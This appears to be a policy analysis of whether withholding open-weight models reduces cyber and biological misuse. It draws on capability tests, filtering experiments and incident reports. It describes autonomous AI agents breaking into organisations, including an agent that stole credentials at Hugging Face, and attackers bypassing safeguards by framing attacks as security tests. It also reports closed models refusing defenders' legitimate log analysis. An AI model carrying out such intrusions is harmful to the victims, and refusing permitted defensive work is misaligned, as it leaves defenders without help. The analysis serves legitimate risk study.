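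If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2 instead of publishing it on 16 June, attackers would have got less far into a company's network with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was already available and looked like an adequate substitute on the general tests. To do as well as with GLM-5.2, they would probably have had to wait for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July. Withholding GLM-5.2 would then have delayed the capability by about six weeks, assuming Moonshot kept to its schedule, and by longer for anyone without the hardware that Kimi K3 needs.

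GLM-5.2 can replace DeepSeek better than the reverse, except on price. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. An attacker who tries thousands of badly defended targets might therefore prefer DeepSeek, even though it is the weaker model. If DeepSeek broke into only one target in twenty, $46 would pay for about 39 attempts, about two of which would succeed, but only one attempt with GLM-5.2. Real computing costs may differ from these prices, especially for people who run the weights themselves.

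Extra ability also matters only for attacks that need it. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 is already good enough for this method, withholding a stronger model would do little to stop attackers who use it, but could still protect people from attacks that GLM-5.3 can't carry out.

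### Biology and chemistry

There is much less evidence on biological weapons, and some of it concerns models' willingness to answer rather than their skill. CAISI asked models sensitive biology questions and recorded how often they answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave useless instructions would look more dangerous than an expert model that refused. Willingness also matters less once the weights are public, since people who download them can remove the model's refusals.

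Other tests do measure knowledge. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, says that DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI's result comes closest to measuring a lag in biology, but neither result shows how rival open-weight models compare with one another.

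There is even less evidence on chemistry. CAISI's evaluation tests it only through general science exams, where a good score shows knowledge of the subject but is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The cyber results can't fill these gaps, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. Programming is a major use of these models, so every developer has a reason to train for it. That training probably also teaches some hacking skill. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so developers have more freedom to leave that knowledge out. Rivals' models could therefore differ more in biology than in cyber.

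A direct way to test for dangerous biological skill is to give some novices a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they perform. The difference is called uplift. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, has published draft practices for evaluating uplift and is accepting comments until February 2027.

### Whether government tests favour American models

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and a presidential plan tasked it with collaborating with leading American AI developers, so it is fair to ask whether its tests favour their models. The Kimi K3 evaluation gives some grounds for doubt. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the evaluation compared Kimi K3's score of 32.2 per cent with an average of 76.2 for top American models that it did not name, which makes the comparison hard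 for outsiders to repeat. CAISI and UK AISI also based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which they acknowledge made the estimate less certain. UK AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

CAISI took several precautions when testing GLM-5.2. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors. It also used the Z.ai prompt that raised the model's mathematics scores.

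If CAISI were biased, we would expect it to find longer lags than other testers do. Its four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 in cyber is as short as any in the table of lags. For general ability, however, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a CAISI estimate twice as long as Epoch's average for the leading open-weight models. CAISI's private tests may explain the difference, but outsiders can't inspect them for bias.

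Chinese state media prefer a measure more flattering to China. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent. Chinese models could still be many months behind if the tests are easy enough for every leading model to score above 90.

Some private testers have also got more favourable results than CAISI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep each found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models in tests of investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. These results and CAISI's could both be right, because GLM-5.2 may be about as good as closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, and notes that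 an attacker has to do both. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and tests only whether it can build the exploit.

These comparisons may understate how useful open-weight models are for misuse. CAISI measured the closed models' full abilities with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. A criminal who can't get an unrestricted closed model may therefore gain more from a new open-weight release than its distance from the frontier suggests.

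## Controlled comparisons of what one developer's restraint removes

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 differ in size, training data and much else, so a gap between their scores on a hacking test is weak evidence of what either developer's caution achieved. It is more useful to compare a model with a version of it trained without the restraint, which measures how much ability the restraint removed, and with the models people can already download, which measures how much of that ability they could get elsewhere. Developers rarely publish either comparison, but Moonshot published something close to both in October 2026.

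### The marginal-risk method

Early studies of open weights often showed that a model could do something harmful, such as write a convincing phishing email, and stopped there. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that a release decision should depend on marginal risk instead. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

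1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against this added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To know how much a model helps phishers, researchers have to compare its emails with the templates criminals already use. Suppose a study finds that the model's emails fool 12 per cent of employees. If the templates fool 11 per cent, the model adds one percentage point, and spam filters might stop most of the extra emails. If the templates fool only 2 per cent, the model adds ten points, which is alarming.

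Most earlier studies had not measured against such a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was too limited to show how much open models added to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people disagreed about misuse partly because studies had covered different steps under different assumptions. For example, one researcher might ask whether a model can help an attacker, while another asks whether it helps more than a search engine does.

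A lack of evidence is different from evidence of low risk, although Kapoor and colleagues thought their method explained why marginal risk was low in some cases. They were writing about the much weaker models of early 2024, so their findings about particular risks are out of date, but their method is still useful.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe a comparison of this kind, which they made before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone can retrain published weights, so testing only the finished model might underestimate the danger. The researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with other developers' open-weight models.

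Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the "High" level of its safety framework in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have slightly increased biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI therefore had two reasons to think the release was safe enough. The model was below a fixed level of danger, and it added little to what rivals had published. Only the second reason matters to the argument against restraint, but this case can't show how much it influenced the decision, since it might have made no difference for a model already below the threshold. A harder case would be a model above the "High" level that a rival had already matched.

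For hacking, a NIST table provides a partial check. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5 per cent and DeepSeek's R1-0528, published about two months earlier, scored 35.5. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly known software flaws, they scored 42.2 and 36.0. So gpt-oss was noticeably ahead of one important rival, but OpenAI's conclusion was about the whole field, and other open-weight models may have been closer. People could reasonably disagree about whether a 14-point lead on Cybench is a substantial advance.

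The same table includes Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot published in November 2025. It scored higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench (50.5 per cent) but lower on Cybench (40.0 per cent). If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, a comparable substitute would have arrived within about three months as measured by CVE-Bench, but later as measured by Cybench.

A worst-case test also depends on how well the testers can imitate an attacker. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than almost any criminal group, so its estimate is cautious for 2025. But people can keep retraining the weights for years, using methods that nobody had thought of at the time of the test.

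### Removing biological knowledge before training

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous by limiting what it learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a trained classifier to decide which of those to drop. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

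Because the models were otherwise alike, the filter probably caused any difference between them. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, or roughly two thousand books. Safeguards added after training had generally lasted no more than a few dozen steps. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best alternative tested.

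This is good evidence that restraint can still work after a model's weights are published, while refusals usually don't. But when the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Filtering removed what the models remembered but not their ability to understand new text, so an attacker who has the right documents, or a tool that finds them, can get around much of the protection.

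It is also uncertain how far the result applies to the models in dispute. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the biology the filter leaves in. A filter might also make a model less useful to people developing vaccines, who need some of the same knowledge, even if it doesn't harm the model's performance in mathematics or history.

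### Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skill in a model it was about to publish. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with much more computing power than it had previously used at that stage. As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security problems among the tasks the model practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

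It then compared the result with a similar version trained without these cuts. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the company's internal test, which uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to build an exploit that runs code of its choice on an isolated machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text. It has three attempts and no strict limit on time or tokens.

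The unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the filtered version solved 81.0 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the older Kimi K3 and for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The table lists these alongside the scores Franzen reports from a separate cyber index by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Moonshot's exploit test | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index |
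|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | not published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 57% (version 1017) |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro share a recipe, so if the 9.5-point gap between them is real, the filter is the most likely cause. Comparing Moonshot's model with a rival's could not establish that.

The gap may be due to chance, though. All four of Moonshot's scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved, but the test could also have 42 tasks or another multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the filter. If chance alone decided which tasks each version failed, two equally capable versions with six failures between them would differ by two or more about two-thirds of the time. The ten-task improvement over Kimi K3 is much harder to attribute to chance. Moonshot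 could reduce the uncertainty by running both versions many more times and publishing the results for each task.

Allowing three tries also hides part of any difference. Suppose every task were equally hard and a model solved it with probability p on each try. It would solve it within three tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)³.

Scores of 90.5 and 81.0 per cent then correspond to a chance of success on a single attempt, p, of about 54 and 43 per cent. That difference would matter more to an attacker who gets only one chance before an alarm goes off than to one who can keep trying. These figures are only a rough guide because real tasks vary in difficulty.

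Even if the measurements are taken at face value, the filter removed only a small part of the model's hacking skill, about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57.2-point improvement over Kimi K3. General programming skill probably explains much of the rest, since understanding a large program and fixing its bugs requires many of the skills needed to exploit them. Biology may be easier to filter because it depends more on specific facts that few other tasks require.

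The 81 per cent score can't be read as the share of systems the model could break into, because attackers don't normally start with a hint and often lack the source code. Moonshot's test also seems easier than ExploitBench, since Kimi K3 ran code of its choice on the target in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of ExploitBench's.

The comparison also doesn't show how long the reduction will last. Antipov points out that people can train the published weights on specialised hacking data, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found may not apply here, because they filtered the data before their models had learned anything, while Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already write some exploits. According to NIST, the US and British testers had found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting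 such work. This gave Moonshot a good reason to reduce the skill itself, but a downloader trying to restore it has a better starting point than with a model that never learned it.

Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro kept its general coding ability. The released model's high scores on coding tests are consistent with this, but measuring any loss would require the unfiltered version's scores on the same tests. Outsiders can test the published weights, but they can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has an obvious reason to keep private.

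### Which baseline Moonshot chose

Moonshot explained its decision partly by what other models could do. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro less capable in this area than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

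Comparing an open model with the full capabilities of closed ones understates the risk it adds, because criminals can rarely use closed models without their safeguards. The second step of the marginal-risk method estimates the risk without open models, which would include only the help criminals can actually get from closed ones. A model could be well behind the frontier and still be the most useful hacking tool that anyone can run in private.

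DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a better baseline because its weights were free to download from September. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that it has 552 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Kimi, so anyone able to run Kimi could probably run it too. On Moonshot's test, the released K3.1 Pro does slightly worse than V4.1-Flash, so it adds nothing to the best exploit-building ability already available. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro scores seven points higher, so it does add something, even after filtering.

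The two results need not contradict each other. The index may cover skills that Moonshot's test leaves out, and the testers may have used different versions of DeepSeek's model. But a developer would conclude that its release was harmless at the margin if it relied only on its own test instead of the index. The released model scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test, a gap that may amount to a single task.

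### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent took a similar step in November 2026 with Hy4. It filtered out training material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, and kept only the cybersecurity data it considers defensive, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and was committed to "a more responsible approach" to training and release.

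Reuters doesn't report any measurement of the filter's effect, and Moonshot's experience is a reason not to assume it was large. A low score for Hy4 on a hacking test wouldn't show that the filter worked, because Hy4 might be a weaker model overall. To show that, Tencent would have to train a second version without the filter, as Moonshot did, or at least show that Hy4 is unusually bad at hacking for a model that programs as well as it does.

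The categories that Tencent removed also have legitimate uses. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems, and analysts use reverse engineering to learn what malware does. Even a filter that worked perfectly might therefore hinder defenders. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, thinks legitimate and harmful uses are even harder to separate in biology, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish news report. Techkoll also notes that news outlets disagreed about whether Hy4 was already out. Reuters described it as released on 4 November, while another outlet still called it a forthcoming open-weight model five days later.

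### When another model supplies what was removed

A filter can work exactly as intended and still protect nobody, if another open-weight model has the missing ability. Let u be the unfiltered model's score on a test of some dangerous capability, f the filtered model's score, and r the score of the best rival whose weights are available. By filtering, the developer lowers the best score available to the public by

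max(u, r) − max(f, r).

By Moonshot's own figures, this is 4.8 points (90.5 − 85.7). The filter removed 9.5 points from Kimi, but about half of those were already available from DeepSeek's model. Filtering Kimi down to 50 per cent would have made it less useful for defence without protecting people any better, because attackers could still have used DeepSeek's model.

If the Artificial Analysis index is more accurate, the filter did more good. Kimi scored higher than DeepSeek even after filtering, so DeepSeek couldn't replace whatever Moonshot removed. A stronger filter would also have been worthwhile, until Kimi's score fell to DeepSeek's 57 per cent. The index has no score for the unfiltered version, so the number of points the filter removed is unknown.

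Either way, the protection is temporary. Kimi's score on Moonshot's test rose 47.7 points between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro, which came out about three months later. A rival that matched the filtered model and then improved a fifth as much would supply everything Moonshot had removed.

Attackers can also combine models. Someone might use Kimi to plan a long operation and DeepSeek to write the exploits, or fine-tune Kimi on exploits that DeepSeek has produced. In biology, an unfiltered model could do what the search tool did in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, supplying a more capable filtered model with the facts it lacks. Older weights would be enough for this. DeepSeek-R1, which beat the human average on a virology test, has been public since January 2025, and filtering new models cannot undo its release.

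Filters work better when several developers use them. If DeepSeek had also cut V4.1-Flash from 85.7 to 76 per cent, people relying on these two models would have lost all 9.5 points that Moonshot removed from Kimi. If only DeepSeek had filtered, people with enough hardware could have downloaded an unfiltered Kimi that scored 90.5 per cent.

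## Documented uses of open weights by militaries, attackers and defenders

Capability tests can show that one model could replace another in an attack, but not which one attackers would choose. Records of use show which models people chose when several were available. The best-known early case involves Meta's Llama and the Chinese military.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing military intelligence. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that the team built ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogue records to converse and answer questions about military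 subjects. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

ChatBIT's quality is unclear. The researchers wrote that it beat some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't say how they measured this or whether the military was using it. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, judged that ChatBIT appeared to have done well in demonstrations of intelligence work and mission support. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records a "drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch.

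Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which prohibited military applications (Fortune, 2024) and espionage. But Meta had few ways to enforce a licence against people who already had the weights. Three days after the report, Meta made Llama available to the US government for national security work, which *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes as a major policy change. Until then, the licence had probably constrained American defence contractors more than the Chinese researchers, who ignored it.

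Whether the ChatBIT team could have managed without Llama depends on when the project started. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the original Llama. In the spring of 2023, the researchers would have had few Chinese models of similar size to choose from. By the end of September, the Chinese start-up Baichuan had published a model with 13 billion parameters and Alibaba one with 14 billion. Withholding Llama might therefore have delayed the project by some months or forced the team to start from a weaker model, but it probably wouldn't have prevented ChatBIT.

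If the base was the original Llama, the case also shows that restricting access to weights may not stop them from spreading. Meta had offered those weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online about a week later.

Other Chinese groups chose Llama. Two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air, and another paper described using Llama to process data for the police. If comparable Chinese models were already available when these groups chose Llama, it must have had some advantage for them, even if only familiarity.

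By 2025, the Chinese military was turning to domestic models. In October, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the PLA no longer needed Llama. It makes ChatBIT look like a case of preemption, in which a backup would have led to much the same result. It is weaker evidence of how well the PLA would have managed without Llama in 2023. Llama was still free to download in 2025, so Meta's restraint did not cause the switch, and the PLA probably had political reasons to prefer Chinese technology.

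### What other developers took from Llama

Some commercial rivals also built on Llama without needing its weights. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, published a model called Yi-34B in November 2023. Programmers noticed that its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, matched Llama's except for the names of two components. 01.AI restored the original names and said it had trained the weights from scratch on its own data.

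According to their technical reports, Alibaba's first Qwen models and DeepSeek's first language model also largely followed Llama's design. Meta had described that design in a research paper, so all three companies could have copied it even if Meta had kept the weights private. They would have lost some convenience, because programmers had already written a lot of software for running Llama models. A release threshold that covers only weights would not have prevented this copying.

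In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six models smaller than its R1 model, two starting from Llama's weights and four from Qwen's. It trained all six on the same set of about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. The results are therefore an unusually direct test of whether Qwen could replace Llama. The table gives the percentage scores DeepSeek published for the largest model from each family.

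| Test | Started from Qwen (32 billion parameters) | Started from Llama (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.1 | 65.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The Qwen version did about as well with less than half as many parameters. Without Llama, DeepSeek would have published four of these models instead of six, and its users would have lost little apart from a few points on science questions.

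The result applies only to early 2025, though. Qwen's developers had learned from Llama, so Meta's earlier openness helped produce the model that later made Llama replaceable. Considering only the rivals available on the day of a release misses this slower effect. Its size is hard to judge, since much of what Qwen's developers learned came from Meta's papers, and they might have found other designs to copy.

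### Which models attackers choose

In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in, and were originally meant for authorised security testing. The officials said attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Such resellers sell unauthorised access to developer-hosted models. Even if all open-weight developers agreed to withhold suitable models, attackers might therefore turn to resellers instead.

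In July, a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, the framework that has received the most attention. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no model of its own. Users connect it to a model such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi, or to a closed one such as Claude or GPT. Chinese models are the most common on the ARTEX systems that analysts have traced to attackers, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. The FBI attributes this to their balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of noticeable safeguards when the user presents an attack as a security test.

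ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks, makes it easy to switch models. If DeepSeek's Flash models disappeared, attackers could connect GLM or Kimi instead. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that security experts are alarmed that ARTEX can turn any large language model into a powerful hacking tool. This supports the claim that people who misuse one firm's weights would move to a rival's.

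In these records, most attackers chose a cheap model that was good enough, although they could have connected a more capable closed one. This fits less well with the idea that only the most capable model matters. Publishing a model slightly weaker than the best available can therefore still increase the number of attacks, if it is much cheaper to run. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a hacker conference in November that many groups get by with older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the operator asked the model to find a way into a given target, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw.

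CrowdStrike has also described a larger campaign by Vapor Panda, a hacking group that it links to the Chinese state. From 17 October, the group used ARTEX, mostly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity following break-ins at nine of them. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the number of compromised organisations at about 140, including cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attack succeeded. ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while human operators typically issue up to 40.

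In one intrusion, the planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens. If they had used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at its cheapest advertised rate, $0.003 per million tokens for repeated input at off-peak times, the input would have cost

1,400 × $0.003 = $4.20.

The real bill was surely higher, since not all of the input would qualify for that rate, but even a hundred times the price would be small for an espionage group. Vapor Panda could probably have afforded a more expensive model. A petty criminal trying thousands of targets might not be able to, so the loss of a cheap model could reduce that kind of attack but hardly affect espionage.

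Vapor Panda also had resources beyond its AI model. For its attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of data from the organisation's mail server, which contained authentication keys that still worked. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. A different model might well have managed that too, since the stolen keys made the attack much easier.

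### Whether the attackers needed open weights

Attackers can use an open-weight model without downloading it. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes Vapor Panda as using DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, keeping the weights private would not have prevented the attacks, and screening customers would have done more to stop them than a release threshold.

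The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre ran a test that depended on published weights. It connected the AI tool ARTEX to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose safety restrictions someone had removed. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took over a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program for storing source code, in 35 minutes and for about €2. That time excludes identifying the exact version of GitLab, which ARTEX struggled to do.

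The Dutch researchers used an altered version of GLM-5.3 through an outside provider rather than running it on their own machines. The provider could offer it only because Z.ai had published the weights. Attackers can also use altered models this way, so a model's hardware requirements are a weaker barrier to misuse than they seem. Z.ai had planned to strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights, but by November customers could rent a version without safeguards.

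The test didn't compare GLM-5.3 with another model or with a person using ordinary hacking tools, so it can't show how much the model added. The British NCSC thinks frameworks like ARTEX mainly add speed and persistence at low cost, rather than new abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the tools these agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. However, in September someone broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes, through two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software. Investigators think the attacker probably used ARTEX, but the attacker may already have known about the flaws.

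ARTEX's author withdrew it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times, and Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and had already counted 126 for October when Kapko's report came out. ARTEX is a program rather than a set of weights, but people can copy both freely. Its withdrawal is little evidence of what would have happened if its author had never published it.

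### What incident reports leave out

Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. In the Dutch break-in, the intruder created an account with "artex" in its name and left files numbered in ARTEX's format. Those clues suggest the intruder used the ARTEX framework, but it works with many models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 considers DeepSeek popular with these hackers but couldn't always identify the model involved, so the whole increase shouldn't be attributed to DeepSeek.

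The cases investigators see are also a biased sample. A closed model's operator can search its records for abuse, but an open model's developer has no records of its use on a criminal's private server. Analysts learn about private use mainly when attackers make mistakes, such as leaving a control panel open to the internet. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX panels by early November, and the FBI thinks the total is much higher. Careful groups may use different models from careless ones. Incident reports also leave out the people restraint would have stopped, those who gave up because no available model was good enough.

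The timing of the autumn attacks also doesn't show which release mattered. ARTEX had been spreading since July, and DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash in September, just as attacks began to rise, so either could have contributed. A better test would be what attackers did after DeepSeek blocked ARTEX traffic on its own service. If the same groups started using GLM or Kimi within days, that would be strong evidence of substitution. If attacks fell and stayed low, that would indicate the substitutes are worse or harder to use than they look.

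### The Hugging Face intrusion

Defenders use open weights too. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems over a weekend. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved on to other systems. The company then had to work out what the agent had accessed from a log of more than 17,000 events.

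Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Fortune (2026) describes a later Hugging Face report that named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

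Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it, and thought it might be a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI later disclosed that the attack came from a combination of its own private-weight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. Hugging Face did have help from open weights.

The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open-weight model, but weaker evidence for the value of any particular release. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only a month earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was already available. DeepSeek's model was worse at attacking networks, but it might have been good enough at sorting through a log, which is a different task. If attackers could have used a rival's weights instead, defenders often could have too, so an opponent of restraint who dismisses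 the harm from one firm's release on those grounds can't count all of its defensive benefits.

Defenders may still find it harder than attackers to switch models. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check a model before an emergency, which is slow work that a criminal can skip. Some American organisations also refuse to use Chinese models, while an attacker has little reason to care where a model comes from. If an American developer withholds its weights, those organisations could lose their only suitable model while attackers still have one. This is a better argument against restraint by an American firm than the general claim that restraint achieves nothing.

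It matters, though, whether the defender needs the weights or just a model that will answer. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks was arguing against limits on American models, and his claim doesn't show whether another model could have fixed the same bugs. Moonshot was still preparing to publish Kimi K3's weights, so the fixes probably came from its hosted service. A closed developer could offer the same help by relaxing its filters for defenders whose identity it has checked. That would have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its attack logs, which contained credentials, to someone else's computers.

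## How developers reacted to rivals' open releases

The argument against restraint assumes that one firm's decision does not affect what its rivals do. This is hard to test by looking at firms that hold back, because they often do so quietly, but releases are much easier to notice. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within ten weeks Baidu and OpenAI, which had both kept their best models closed, promised open ones.

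### OpenAI's return to open weights

Eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about publishing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). But he said this was his personal view, that some colleagues didn't share it, and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI announced on 31 March that it would publish an open-weight model, and released gpt-oss in August.

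According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Altman later said that without such a release the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, and that this "was a factor in our decision, for sure", though not the only one. Buntz (2025), in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*, dates the remarks to mid-August.

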